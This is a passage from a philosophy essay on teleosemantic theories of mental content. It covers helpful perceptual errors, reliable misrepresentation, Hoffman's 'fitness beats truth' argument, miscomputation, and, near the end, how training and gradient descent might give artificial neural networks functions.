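Vicente doesn't think this solves the problem. An animal like this will also run when a shadow crosses its path or the colours in front of it suddenly change. If we said it had a separate representation for each of these, we couldn't explain what its flights have in common. The list of representations would also get very long if the animal ran only from certain sounds that were quite unlike each other. A more general content, such as *sudden change nearby*, explains the behaviour better. But running could also benefit the animal on some occasions when nothing nearby has suddenly changed,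 and those flights would again be helpful errors.

So choosing a different content changes how often the animal is wrong, but it doesn't rule out errors that help.

### Cheap false alarms and expensive misses

False alarms can be worth having even if running is bad for the animal. Suppose, for illustration, that a predator is present on 2 per cent of the occasions when the animal might run. Failing to run from a predator reduces fitness by 100 units on average, and running when there is no predator reduces it by 1. A lax alarm goes off on 99 per cent of the occasions when there is a predator and 30 per cent of those when there isn't. For a strict alarm, the figures are 80 per cent and 5 per cent. The table compares the two alarms, and an animal that never runs, over 10,000 occasions, 200 of which involve a predator.

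| | Lax alarm | Strict alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators detected | 198 | 160 | 0 |
| Predators missed | 2 | 40 | 200 |
| False alarms | 2,940 | 490 | 0 |
| Share of occasions with an error | 29.4% | 5.3% | 2% |
| Total cost | 3,140 | 4,490 | 20,000 |
| Average cost per occasion | 0.314 | 0.449 | 2 |

The lax alarm is wrong more than five times as often as the strict one, but it leaves the animal better off, so selection would favour it. The animal that never runs is wrong least often, if we count its calm as representing that there is no predator, but it fares by far the worst. These results depend on how harmful it is to miss a predator. The lax alarm detects 38 more predators than the strict one but raises 2,450 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more than about 65 times as much harm as a false alarm.

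Randolph Nesse, who works on evolutionary medicine, calls this the *smoke-detector principle*. We put up with a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns the toast because one that stayed silent during a fire would be much worse. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed a more general account, *error management theory*. On this account, if one kind of error was more harmful than another throughout a species' history, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful kind, even where this makes errors more frequent overall.

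Burge is therefore right that selection doesn't favour accuracy as such. But only 198 of the lax alarm's 3,138 signals, about 6 per cent, are true. Can it still mean *predator*?

We can test this by imagining an animal that runs at random on 30 per cent of occasions. It would also have 2,940 false alarms, but it would detect only 60 of the 200 predators and miss 140, losing 16,940 units in total. An animal with the lax alarm would lose 13,800 fewer units, entirely because it would detect 138 more predators. True alarms are rare, but they explain why selection would favour the lax alarm over random running, and on Millikan's theory that is enough to make the alarm represent predators.

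Millikan has a reason to say the alarm has the simpler content that a predator is there, rather than that one is more likely than usual. When running saved the animal's ancestors, it did so because a predator was actually there. Reading the alarm as a claim about likelihood would make most alarms accurate, and it may describe the animal's evidence well, since the chance that there is a predator rises from 2 per cent to about 6 per cent when the lax alarm goes off.

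Graham draws the same distinction between effective and reliable devices. Hearts have to pump all the time to be useful, while sperm, an example he takes from Millikan, have the function of fertilising eggs although hardly any do so. He thinks that predator alarms are more like sperm but that most perceptual systems are more like hearts.

De Sá Pereira is less satisfied with Millikan's answer to Burge, which uses the alarm calls of monkeys. He doubts that these calls involve perceptual constancies, and so doubts that we can learn anything about perception from them. This is a fair worry about the example, but the calculation would be the same if the caller did use constancies to recognise a leopard at different distances.

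### A predator that looks too close

Other helpful errors are more regular. Christopher Peacocke described a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and survives more often as a result, presumably because it runs sooner. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions this example and adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases, in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help us tell things apart.

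Millikan and Papineau would reject the claim that Peacocke's animal sees the predator as 20 feet away if the state in its brain has only ever occurred when a predator was 30 feet away, and has helped because the predator was at that distance. They would say that the state represents a predator at 30 feet. The animal would then be cautious but accurate.

The case for calling the animal wrong is stronger if it also uses the state for other purposes. Suppose the same state occurs when a bush is 20 feet away, and guides the animal to the berries on it. That use is a reason to think the state represents a distance of 20 feet, and is therefore inaccurate when a predator causes it. Teleosemantics can then allow a useful, permanent error about predators, because the state is accurate about other things. Millikan could still avoid this result if the part of the brain that makes the animal flee is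 a separate consumer, for which the state means 30 feet. The example includes too little detail about the animal to decide.

### Getting it wrong every time

The errors described so far all involve states that are sometimes accurate. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) asks whether a state could be inaccurate every time and still be useful. In statistics, an exam is *reliable* if the same people get similar scores whenever they take it, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. She thinks a mental state, like an exam, could be reliable without being valid.

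On her definition, a state *reliably misrepresents* a property if it represents things as having the property, most or all of them lack it, and the error is the same in similar circumstances. Her main example is colour. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured, and that objects only reflect different proportions of the light that falls on them. If they are right, your experience of your car as red is always inaccurate. But the car looks the same colour to you every day, so you can still find it in a car park by searching for something that looks red.

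Taste might be similar. Perhaps nothing in the world is sweet or bitter in the way our experiences present it. Sugary foods would still taste different from many poisonous ones, and this difference would help keep us alive. In this paper, Mendelovici argues only that our experiences of colour and taste could be inaccurate, and that a theory of content shouldn't rule this out.

She objects that teleosemantics almost rules out errors that help an organism succeed. Suppose your experiences of red help you because they track a certain way of reflecting light. Your ancestors lived in much the same world, so the experiences presumably helped them for the same reason. According to teleosemantics, the experiences then represent that way of reflecting light, so they are accurate.

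Teleosemantics could allow colour experiences to be inaccurate if the world was once coloured but no longer is. Your ancestors' experiences would have got their content by matching real colours, and yours would have inherited it. But Mendelovici points out that this couldn't last, because the experiences would stay useful by tracking reflected light and in later generations would come to represent that instead. Teleosemantics can't allow what she calls a *clean case*, in which a state is inaccurate every time but is also useful, stable over many generations and reliably caused by something in the environment.

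Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that the theory can handle most cases of reliable misrepresentation and that the rest shouldn't worry us. His example of an easy case is the cockroach, which has two short appendages at its rear that sense moving air. When the air moves fast enough, certain nerve cells fire and the cockroach takes evasive action. Artiga takes this firing to mean roughly that a predator is around, which is probably false most of the time, as with the lax alarm. The case fits Mendelovici's definition of reliable misrepresentation, but teleosemantics can handle it.

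In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) accepts the correction and changes "most or all" to "all" in her definition. She also doubts that the cockroach example fitted the original definition, because many different things can set off a false alarm.

Artiga gives examples that come closer to the stricter definition. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than a circle of the same size surrounded by small ones. People make this mistake every time they see the figure. Artiga explains it as a by-product of a system for seeing size that selection favoured because it is usually right. Mendelovici agrees that teleosemantics can explain the illusion but doubts that it is a case of reliable misrepresentation, since the same representation of size is accurate when a circle is that size.

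A toad raised in a laboratory is a better example. If its visual states represent flies, and the only small dark things it ever sees are food pellets, then it mistakes pellets for flies all its life. If flies went extinct, every toad would be in this position, like the bees whose fields had all been mown.

Artiga agrees that teleosemantics rules out the clean cases, but he doesn't see why this is a problem, since the theory holds that a state represents whatever explains its selection and so can't allow it to represent something else. Mendelovici replies that we can still criticise a consequence that follows immediately from a theory, and she gives two reasons for thinking that this one is unacceptable.

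Mendelovici takes one of her reasons from psychology. People can compare objects by how heavy they feel, but they may also infer that a rock that is hard to lift on Earth would be hard to lift on the moon. She thinks a plausible explanation is that the experience of heaviness represents a property of the rock itself, when it actually tracks a relation between the rock and other things. The experience would then always be inaccurate, though very useful to anyone who has to carry rocks. She leaves open whether this explanation is right, and objects to a theory of content that settles the question in advance.

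A teleosemantic theorist can explain the mistake in another way. The experience may accurately represent how hard the rock is to lift here, and the error may come from a belief that it would be just as hard to lift anywhere. To choose between these explanations, we would need evidence, independent of the mistaken inference, about what the experience represents.

Mendelovici also argues that teleosemantics makes it too easy to show that things exist. If we can't have useful experiences of colour unless there are or were colours, we can show that colours are real by examining ourselves instead of the world. Artiga replies that scientists often reason from an animal's capacities to what its ancestors met. For example, some psychologists think that mammals evolved a readiness to fear spiders. Their critics object that only about 0.1 per cent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, too few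 for the fear to have been worth having. Both sides assume that if the fear evolved for avoiding poisonous spiders, there must have been enough of them around.

Artiga also denies that we could prove the existence of colours just by examining ourselves. He thinks that what an experience of red represents depends on what explained its selection, which scientists have to discover. If they found that our colour experiences had never tracked anything, he would conclude that the experiences represent nothing, and so misrepresent nothing. He admits that this view is unattractive, but he also finds it unattractive to deny that things are coloured.

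Mendelovici compares this defence to a theory that she is psychic, which implies that whatever she imagines is true. A believer could make this implication trivial by saying that "she imagines it" just means "it is true", but nobody should find that reassuring. Similarly, she thinks Artiga makes the step from experience to reality look harmless only by assuming the theory she is questioning.

Mendelovici would need a way to tell what an experience represents without relying on what it has usefully tracked to turn her argument into a counterexample. As Artiga says, any theory that makes content depend on the environment implies that we can't discover contents by introspection alone. On such a theory, people looking at a tomato could be representing a way of reflecting light even if it seems obvious to them that they are seeing a simple red surface.

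It is also unclear whether Burge could use the colour example against teleosemantics. He too ties the contents of perception to the environment, so he would have to explain how our ancestors' perceptual systems came to represent colours if nothing had ever been coloured.

### Does fitness beat truth?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, thinks evolution gives us good reason to expect systematic error. *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, by Hoffman, Singh and Mark, describes evolutionary games and computer simulations of selection in which accurate perception can die out in competition with perception tuned to fitness.

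Suppose an animal needs water but can drown in too much of it, and its visual system can produce only a few different sensations. It could use them to sort amounts of water from least to most. Or it could have one sensation for amounts that are good for it and others for amounts that are bad, whether too small or too large. With the second system, the animal learns less about how much water there is but more about where to drink.

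In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) turn this idea into a theorem about two kinds of animal that compete for territories and have the same senses. A "Truth" animal works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation, then picks the sensation for which that state would be best for it. A "Fitness-only" animal works out the average benefit of everything that could have caused each sensation, then picks the sensation with the highest average.

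They illustrate the difference with three foods and two sensations. Call the foods A, B and C, and suppose the sensations are a sharp smell and a mild one. Out of every 28 encounters the animal has with food, 4 are with A, 12 with B and 12 with C. The table shows how often each food has each smell.

| Food | Benefit from eating it | Encounters with a sharp smell | Encounters with a mild smell |
|---|---|---|---|
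| A | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Average benefit | | 65 ÷ 13 = 5 | 99 ÷ 15 = 6.6 |

The Truth animal reasons that food with a sharp smell is most probably B and food with a mild smell is most probably C. B is better than C, so it chooses the sharp smell and gets 5 units on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses the mild smell and gets 6.6 units on average, because mild-smelling food is more likely than sharp-smelling food to be A, which is very nourishing. Over time, Fitness-only animals would probably drive Truth animals to extinction.

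The theorem applies to large populations and covers all possible ways benefits and probabilities could be distributed over states of the world. If an animal has *n* different sensations, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This minimum is 1/3 with 4 sensations, 8/10 with 11, and 98/100 with 101. With two or three sensations, as in the example of the foods, the formula gives no useful minimum. Fitness-only can fail to dominate only if both animals prefer the same territory, and Prakash and colleagues calculate that this becomes less likely as the number of sensations grows.

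This calculation treats the two animals' preferences as unrelated, which is reasonable if two nearly identical states of the world can have completely different effects on an animal, as the theorem allows. But in real environments, a pond that is slightly deeper than another is usually about as good to drink from. The most probable depth is then a fairly good guide to the average benefit, and the two animals will often choose the same pond. So a result about all possible distributions of benefits may have little bearing on the ones that animals actually face.

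The Truth animal also loses mainly because it discards information, rather than because it aims at truth. It knows how likely each food is given each smell, but acts as if the most likely food were certain. An animal that tried to represent the world accurately could keep all the probabilities and weigh them by the benefits, and it would then choose exactly as the Fitness-only animal does. Like the lax alarm, the example shows that acting only on your best guess can be a mistake.

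Prakash and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that the theorem supports Hoffman's *interface theory of perception*, according to which our senses evolved to guide useful behaviour and hide the real world from us. On this view, objects in the world may not have shapes or colours, or even be arranged in three dimensions, although we see them that way.

The conclusion requires a standard of accuracy that a teleosemantic theorist would reject. In the model, a perception is accurate if it picks out the most probable state of the world as the modeller has described it, whatever use the animal makes of it. A teleosemantic theorist would ask how the sensations had helped the animal's ancestors. If a sensation occurs when there is the right amount of water to drink, and has been useful for that reason, then that is what it represents. It isn't wrong about the number of litres, because it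 doesn't represent that number.

It is less clear what the mild smell represents. Of the 99 units of benefit that the animal gets from 15 mild-smelling foods, 60 come from the 3 that are A. Millikan might therefore say that the smell represents A, which would make it false 12 times out of 15 and similar to the cockroach's alarm. Or she might say that it represents food of any kind, since all three kinds do the animal some good, which would make it always true. On either reading, the smell has been accurate at least some of the times it was useful.

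### One pond, two purposes

Hoffman's models give the animal one goal at a time. Martínez and others have replied with models in which varied goals favour accurate perception. To see why this might happen, suppose that a thirsty animal encounters ponds of four possible depths. The shallowest are too muddy to drink from, and crocodiles live in the deepest. The animal also sometimes needs to wade across a pond.

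| Depth of pond | Good to drink from? | Safe to wade across? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | No | Yes |
| 2 metres | Yes | Yes |
| 3 metres | Yes | No |
| 4 metres | No | No |

Suppose a tall animal drinks from and wades through water of four different depths. For drinking alone, it would need only two sensations, one for the middle depths and one for the others. Two would also be enough for wading alone, but they would group the depths differently. If the same sensations have to serve both purposes, the animal needs four, because no two depths are alike for both drinking and wading. A visual system that evolved only to be useful would then have to distinguish every depth, just as an accurate one would.

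The animal could avoid this if its sensations changed with its goals, so that ponds looked one way when it was thirsty and another when it wanted to cross them. Human vision doesn't seem to work like that, at least not much. A stick looks much the same whether you want to burn it or throw it for a dog.

Prakash and colleagues consider a related objection, that what is good for an animal changes from moment to moment. They answer that both of their animals face the same benefits at any moment, so Fitness-only still wins. But a Fitness-only animal has to work out a new average whenever the benefits change, which requires keeping track of how probable each state of the world is. An animal with changing needs therefore has to carry much information about the world, even if it never settles on a single best guess about which state it is in.

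A teleosemantic theory can also assign ordinary contents more easily when an animal uses the same states for several goals. The pond's depth explains why the animal's sensations have helped it both to drink and to wade, while the pond's being *good to drink from* explains only the drinking. Papineau made a similar point about the kimu, whose brain state might well represent red if they also used it to find apples.

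The example doesn't answer Mendelovici's argument, though. The animal has to see the four depths as different, but it could do this by seeing the ponds as four colours that water doesn't have. Its vision would serve it equally well, however many goals we added, as long as each depth always looked the same. A teleosemantic theorist would say that these apparent colours are just the animal's way of representing depth. Mendelovici could say that the animal is wrong about every pond it has ever seen, but she would have to explain what makes its visual states represent colours, if colours have never caused them and matching a colour has never helped the animal.

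## Correct computation as a third standard

Philosophers who think that brains compute call a third standard, distinct from accuracy and success, *correct computation*. A system computes correctly when its processing yields the output that the function it is computing assigns to the input it received. A function in this mathematical sense is a rule that pairs inputs with outputs, as subtraction pairs 10 and 3 with 7. A system that yields some other output *miscomputes*. An animal that saw every pond in a colour that water doesn't have might be wrong about all of them even though its brain had computed correctly, and whether it gets a drink is a separate question from both.

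### One reading and one move

Shea's robot finds its charger by subtracting its position from a target, and it keeps checking where it is, so it can correct errors along the way. Suppose a cruder robot reads its position once, does one subtraction, moves by the result and stops. It starts at position 3, and the charger is at 10. Its register *t* holds 10, *r* holds its reading of its own position, and δ should equal *t* − *r*. In the table, δ is accurate if it equals 7, the actual distance to the charger.

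| What happens | *r* | δ | Is the subtraction correct? | Is δ accurate? | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Yes | Yes | 10, at the charger |
| It misreads its position | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Yes | No | 8 |
| The subtraction adds 2 | 3 | 10 − 3 + 2 = 9 | No | No | 12 |
| It misreads its position and the subtraction adds 2 | 5 | 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 | No | Yes | 10, at the charger |
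| The wheels slip and lose 2 units | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| It misreads its position and someone pushes it 2 units further | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Yes | No | 10, at the charger |

If noise upsets the subtraction, δ misrepresents the distance, which is how Shea explains the robot's failure. But δ also misrepresents the distance when a perfect subtraction starts from a bad reading. The two faults need different repairs. When the robot only misreads its position, the subtraction circuit needs no repair, because 10 − 5 is 5. When it has both faults, they cancel out, and an engineer who fixed only the sensor would send the robot past the charger to 12.

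People wearing goggles that shift everything they see to one side probably make the same kind of error as the robot that misreads where it is. Their brains start with the wrong location for the target, process it correctly, and so guide the finger to the wrong place.

In this robot, a faulty subtraction always goes with at least one inaccurate register. If *r* and *t* are both accurate, then *t* − *r* is the real distance, and any other value of δ is wrong. Other systems can miscompute while all their states are accurate. Suppose an animal's alarm should go off only when a sound is louder than a certain level. A leopard approaches quietly, the animal's ear correctly registers a quiet sound, and a stray nerve impulse sets off the alarm anyway. The alarm is accurate because a leopard is there, but the animal has miscomputed because the sound was below the level that should trigger the alarm.

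This can happen because the rule that takes the animal from loudness to danger is good but fallible, whereas subtraction always gives an accurate output from accurate inputs. Perception is more like the alarm than like subtraction, because objects of different colours can send the same light to the eye, so correct processing can't guarantee that the animal sees the right colour.

### What makes an output wrong

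So far we have assumed that the robot is supposed to compute *t* − *r*. But a circuit that receives 10 and 5 and outputs 7 has given the right answer for *t* − *r* + 2. Whatever a device does, there is some function it has computed correctly. To say that it miscomputed, we need a reason to hold it to one function rather than another.

A common view of computation gives us no such reason. On this view, a physical system computes a function if we can map the steps of the computation onto causes and effects within the system. Coelho Mollo (2021), in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, objects that nearly everything would then compute something, since nearly everything has causes and effects inside it. And because causes and effects alone don't make any output right or wrong, there would be no objective miscomputation.

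He prefers the view, which he shares with Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, that a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose is to compute. To compute, it must change its internal states according to a rule that depends on only some of their physical features. The robot's circuit, for instance, might respond to the voltages in its registers but not to the colour of the wires. If the mechanism is supposed to compute one function and a defect or overload makes it compute another, it miscomputes. If the circuit burns out and yields nothing, it malfunctions without miscomputing, because it hasn't computed anything.

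This view also excludes most of the body. Blood vessels in the brain keep the computing parts working, much as a fan does in a laptop, but as far as anyone knows they don't compute.

Philosophers disagree about where a computing system's purpose comes from, as they do about hearts. Coelho Mollo thinks it comes from selection or design. He says Piccinini recommends an account of purposes that doesn't depend on history, but he agrees with Justin Garson that such accounts implicitly rely on history. Coelho Mollo accepts that one of two physically identical systems might compute while the other doesn't. Swampman's brain would presumably compute nothing when he first appeared, even though it did everything Davidson's did.

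History can also change what counts as a fault. Suppose nobody designed the robot's circuits, its sensor has always read 2 higher than its position, and its subtraction circuit has always output 2 more than the difference, yet the robot has always reached its charger. On Shea's theory, a reading of 5 then represents position 3, because that correlation explains the robot's success. By the same reasoning, the circuit is supposed to compute *t* − *r* + 2, so neither part has ever gone wrong. The two faults in the table are faults only if the sensor and the circuit used to work differently, or if someone meant them to.

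So on a theory that relies only on past usefulness, a circuit can't have been useful throughout its history while miscomputing every time. Mendelovici objected to a similar consequence for colour, but it seems much easier to accept for computation. You may feel sure that your experience is of a simple red surface, but you probably have no view about what a particular circuit in your visual cortex ought to output.

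We have views about whether things that people designed compute correctly. If a flaw in a calculator's chip has made it get one division wrong since it left the factory, the calculator has always miscomputed that division, even if the error has never harmed its owners.

### Giving purposes to computations only

Jerry Fodor's slogan was that there is no computation without representation. Coelho Mollo follows Miłkowski in reversing it, so that there is no representation without computation. He proposes that purposes determine what a system computes, and some other relation determines what its states represent. One candidate is the kind of resemblance a map has to a city. He doesn't settle on a theory of content, since he wants to show what such theories could gain by starting from computation.

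One advantage is that we can identify a computation without drawing distinctions as fine as those needed to identify a content. We can describe what the frog computes by saying which inputs lead to the output that makes it snap, without settling whether its state represents a fly or food. Coelho Mollo counts two descriptions as descriptions of one computation if they pair the same inputs with the same outputs, so we don't have to appeal to selection to decide between them.

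He also thinks that purposes are easier to assign to computations deep inside the brain. Rosa Cao pointed out that a typical neuron affects behaviour only through a great many others. If its content depends on what selection favoured it for, it may be no more than *that neuron over there is active*, which explains nothing that a wiring diagram wouldn't. But a small computation can still contribute to a larger one. Selection gives the whole system the function of turning sensory input into suitable movement, and each part gets the function of carrying out its own step. In the robot, the whole job is to turn a reading into the right wheel movement, and subtraction is one of the steps.

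This seems right, though we can't work out what each step should be from the whole system's record of success alone. A robot with two faults that cancel out does the whole job perfectly. To find out whether its subtraction circuit is faulty, we need to know how the circuit worked when the robot acquired it, or what the designer intended it to do.

The proposal has a drawback for anyone who hoped that past success would fix content. It may determine that the robot should subtract *r* from *t*, but it doesn't determine that *r* is about the robot's position. If resemblance is to fix the content, another problem is that resemblances are everywhere, as with the vervets' alarm calls and the heights of their predators. Coelho Mollo replies that only states that take part in computation could then be representations. He admits that this narrows the candidates without solving the whole problem.

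### Whether computing requires meaning

Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, also rejects Fodor's slogan. He points out that in the mathematical theory of computation, a person or machine must be able to follow the rules without knowing what the symbols mean. This theory is precise, and he sees no reason to add the much vaguer requirement that the symbols represent something. Some simple machines can check whether a string of symbols obeys a grammar even when the symbols mean nothing.

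His other example is a machine that reads two symbols, each either 0 or 1. It prints 0 if both are 0, and otherwise prints 1. If 1 means *true* and 0 means *false*, the machine computes "or", since its output is true when at least one input is. If we swap the meanings without changing the machine, its output is true only when both inputs are, so it computes "and".

Mark Sprevak argues from such cases that we can't say which function a machine computes without knowing what its symbols mean. Schweizer replies that the machine carries out one procedure, which we can read in two ways, and that the procedure alone is the computation. Coelho Mollo says much the same about the electronic components that perform these operations.

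Schweizer and Coelho Mollo seem to have the stronger argument on this point, because we can tell whether the machine has made a mistake without choosing a reading. If it prints 1 when both symbols are 0, it has broken its rule, whichever symbol means *true*. But Schweizer's argument doesn't explain why that is the machine's rule. A mathematician can define a machine by its list of instructions, so that a different list defines a different machine, but a physical device doesn't come with such a definition. We still need something like a history or a designer to explain why printing the wrong symbol is a mistake and not the correct behaviour of some other machine.

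Schweizer also draws a more radical conclusion, that content explains nothing, even in minds. If the brain computes, its formal procedures and physical causes account for everything it does, and content is only a convenient description added from outside. Shea could accept the point about causes but reply that content explains something else, namely why the robot's various journeys all end at the charger.

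Someone who agrees with Fodor that computing requires representation can still distinguish correct computation from accurate representation. An argument can be valid even if a premise is false. Similarly, a robot that represents itself as being at 5 and the charger as being at 10 should conclude that it has 5 units to go, even if it is really at 3.

### Numbers and edges

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes the difference another way, by giving the same state two kinds of content. The first is *mathematical content*. For Egan, saying that a device computes a function is the same as treating its inputs and outputs as representing the numbers, or other mathematical objects, that the function relates. The second is *cognitive content*, which concerns things in the world that matter to the task, like edges or the positions of objects.

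Egan takes one of her examples from Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain works out where the hand is from the muscles and joints, and where the target is from the eyes. It then subtracts the hand's location from the target's and converts the difference into changes in the angles of the joints. The subtraction is like the robot's, except that it involves directions as well as distances. If the target is 30 centimetres to the right and 20 forward, and the hand is 10 to the right and 5 forward, the hand has to move 20 to the right and 15 forward. Egan remarks that a sailor could do the same computation to find the course to buried treasure.

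Her other main example is a mechanism in David Marr's theory of vision that calculates how sharply the intensity of light changes across the image on the retina. In our world, sharp changes often occur at the edges of objects, so the calculation helps us see. In poor light the mechanism may misrepresent a shadow as an edge, but it still computes the same mathematical function. It would also compute that function if it were part of an animal's hearing, or if light behaved so differently that the result didn't help with seeing.

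Egan adds in a note that mathematical content can also be inaccurate if the device malfunctions, so on her account miscomputation is a kind of misrepresentation about numbers. When the robot misreads its position and its subtraction wrongly adds 2 to the result, δ gives the wrong answer to 10 − 5 but the right distance to the charger.

This description is neat, but it still relies on our knowing which function the device is supposed to compute. Egan doesn't think evolutionary purposes can link a brain state to a number, and she doubts that computational theories need any such natural link. Researchers choose a function that they already understand well and that helps explain how people see or grasp things. But she accepts that the mechanism itself may have evolved to do what it does. A natural way to combine the views is to use the mechanism's history to explain why some outputs are mistakes,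 and mathematics to describe what the right outputs would have been.

### Noisy brains

The brain's computations can be judged correct or incorrect even when the behaviour they produce does a person no good. Rupert, who objects that psychology doesn't set out to explain success, considers using this point to defend Shea. If the brain computes a definite function, that function determines which outputs are correct. The brain of a man who is starving himself may carry out each step of a computation correctly. Shea could then look for success in the individual steps, including those behind doodles and delusions, instead of in what the whole person does.

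Rupert sees some promise in this, but he doubts that brains are orderly enough. Even when part of a brain computes a function, it often does so imprecisely, and the function may change from moment to moment. The functions that seem stable are narrow, such as computing the difference between the images in the two eyes. These rarely produce behaviour by themselves, since their results mix with those of many other processes. He thinks it ambitious to hope that learning could determine how much each process contributed and so give each a definite function.

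He also doesn't think it helps to say that a brain has the competence to compute an exact function but performs it badly. By the same reasoning, Rupert could claim to have the competence to play tennis as well as Roger Federer and to fall short only in performance, but an examination of Rupert's muscles and nerves would show that he lacks that competence.

The tennis example is a good reason not to credit a brain with whatever competence we like, but it is less of a problem for a theory based on history, since Rupert's muscles have never won him a match by doing what Federer's do. Noise doesn't rule out a function either. Suppose the robot's charger is 1 unit wide and centred on position 10, and its subtraction is usually out by 0.2 or 0.3, which has never stopped it from charging. This history gives us reason to say that the circuit should yield something within about half a unit of *t*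 − *r*, but not that it should subtract exactly. An output that is out by 2 is still a mistake, but there may be no definite answer as to whether one that is out by 0.5 is.

Rupert's worry about shifting functions is harder to answer. If a group of neurons joins one network briefly and then another, it may never do the same job often enough for any function to explain why the group is there. Neuroscientists would have to determine whether much of the brain works this way.

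Rupert also reads Marr differently from Egan, who takes the mathematical description to be the central part of the theory. He thinks that Marr and others ask what it would be useful for the brain to compute mainly because this is an efficient way to learn about its actual, messier mechanisms. If Rupert is right, a failure to match the textbook function may show only that the textbook function was an idealisation.

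### What Burge says about computation

In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge describes a mismatch between accuracy and fitness, not one involving correct computation. He does say there that perceptual systems form their states by following algorithms, and his later *Perception* again treats the formation of perceptual states as computation. But calling a process a computation doesn't specify what would make it incorrect, or claim that correct computation and fitness can occur without each other.

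His account of perception does imply that normal processing can produce an inaccurate perception, since the visual system may follow the same formation law in an illusion as in an accurate perception. It is less clear what he should say about a visual system that departs from the law. A regularity like Kepler's laws describes what happens. If a planet strayed from its orbit, astronomers would look for what had disturbed it, and nobody would say the planet had made a mistake.

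Burge could say that the visual system ought to follow its law because it has the function of representing accurately, and it usually does so by following the law. The standard for correct computation would then come from the standard for accuracy. But this wouldn't cover the earliest stages of vision. Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, holds that their results only register features of the environment, so they can't be accurate or inaccurate. He would need another standard for those stages, and a biological one seems the obvious choice.

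He also disagrees with Schweizer about whether meaning matters to computation. According to *burge on perception and representation*, a Brains blog post about one of his talks, he said that the theory of computation doesn't require us to describe computations without referring to what their states represent. He suspected that people insist on leaving this out because they have already decided that the mind must be physical. So he might not accept that we can say which computation a visual system carries out before we know what it perceives.

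Coelho Mollo extends Burge's objection to computation, raising a similar worry that his own view has to answer. If selection favours only useful behaviour, perhaps it can't give a brain the function of computing anything. He replies that most biological functions consist in turning certain kinds of input into certain kinds of output, as digestion turns food into energy. A brain can have the function of computing something because doing so led to useful behaviour often enough. This doesn't require success every time, so the robot can compute correctly and still miss its charger.

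The reply resembles what Graham says about accuracy, but it is easier to defend for computation. Vicente reads Burge as arguing that selection can't favour accuracy because accuracy isn't an effect of a state. By contrast, outputting 7 when given 10 and 3 is an effect of the robot's circuit, and the circuit can produce it wherever the robot is.

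## What gives the parts of an artificial network their functions

We can say that a circuit has miscomputed only by appealing to its history or its designer. An artificial neural network has both, but they can support different conclusions. Engineers choose what the network is for, while an automatic training process shapes nearly all of its parts, often in ways the engineers don't understand.

An artificial network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a *weight*, which determines how strongly one unit affects the next, and the weights normally stay the same after training. *Activations* are the numbers the units take on while handling a particular input, and they change with every input. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) propose in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the activations of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots like ChatGPT,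 refer to things in the world and can be true or false.

### Scoring and adjusting

Suppose a small network has to output 1 when a picture shows a dog and 0 when it doesn't. One of its internal units, A, happens to be active whenever there is a dog, and another, B, whenever there is grass. Each active unit adds its weight to the output, and both weights start at 0.5. After each picture, a training program compares the output with the right answer and changes the weight of each active unit by a fifth of the error, in the direction that would have reduced the error.

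| Picture | Output | Right answer | A's weight afterwards | B's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on sand | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Empty lawn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dog on a lawn | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dog on sand | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| Empty lawn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

If these adjustments continue, A's weight approaches 1 and B's approaches 0, so the network's output comes to depend on A, the unit that correlates with dogs. In a larger network, the program also adjusts the connections leading into A, which can make A better at detecting dogs. This method is called *gradient descent*.

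Engineers train a language model in much the same way on an enormous amount of text. Given the words "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then adjusts the weights so that "way" gets a higher probability next time. In a second phase, called *fine-tuning*, people or other AI systems usually rate the model's responses, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely.

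### Selection without competitors

Natural selection usually works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring. Training may involve only one network, which has no offspring. If selection requires competitors, training a single network doesn't count as selection.

Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that it doesn't require them. His example is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, that opens on a particular phrase. Someone who spun every wheel once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit on the phrase. If each wheel stuck as soon as it showed the right letter, opening the lock would take about ten minutes. There is only ever one lock, but it reaches a very improbable state because it keeps its partial successes. Neander had made a similar point using a lottery ticket.

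Arthur gives three conditions for this kind of selection. A system's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as those just before it. Arthur includes neural networks among the examples, and the small network shows why. A's weight changed by 0.1 after the first error but only 0.08 after the second, because the error had shrunk. Weights that predict well therefore last longer than weights that predict badly, and small steps keep each set of weights similar to the last.

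The condition about random variation is harder to meet, since gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge this difference from natural selection but don't think it matters for teleosemantics. They argue that both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

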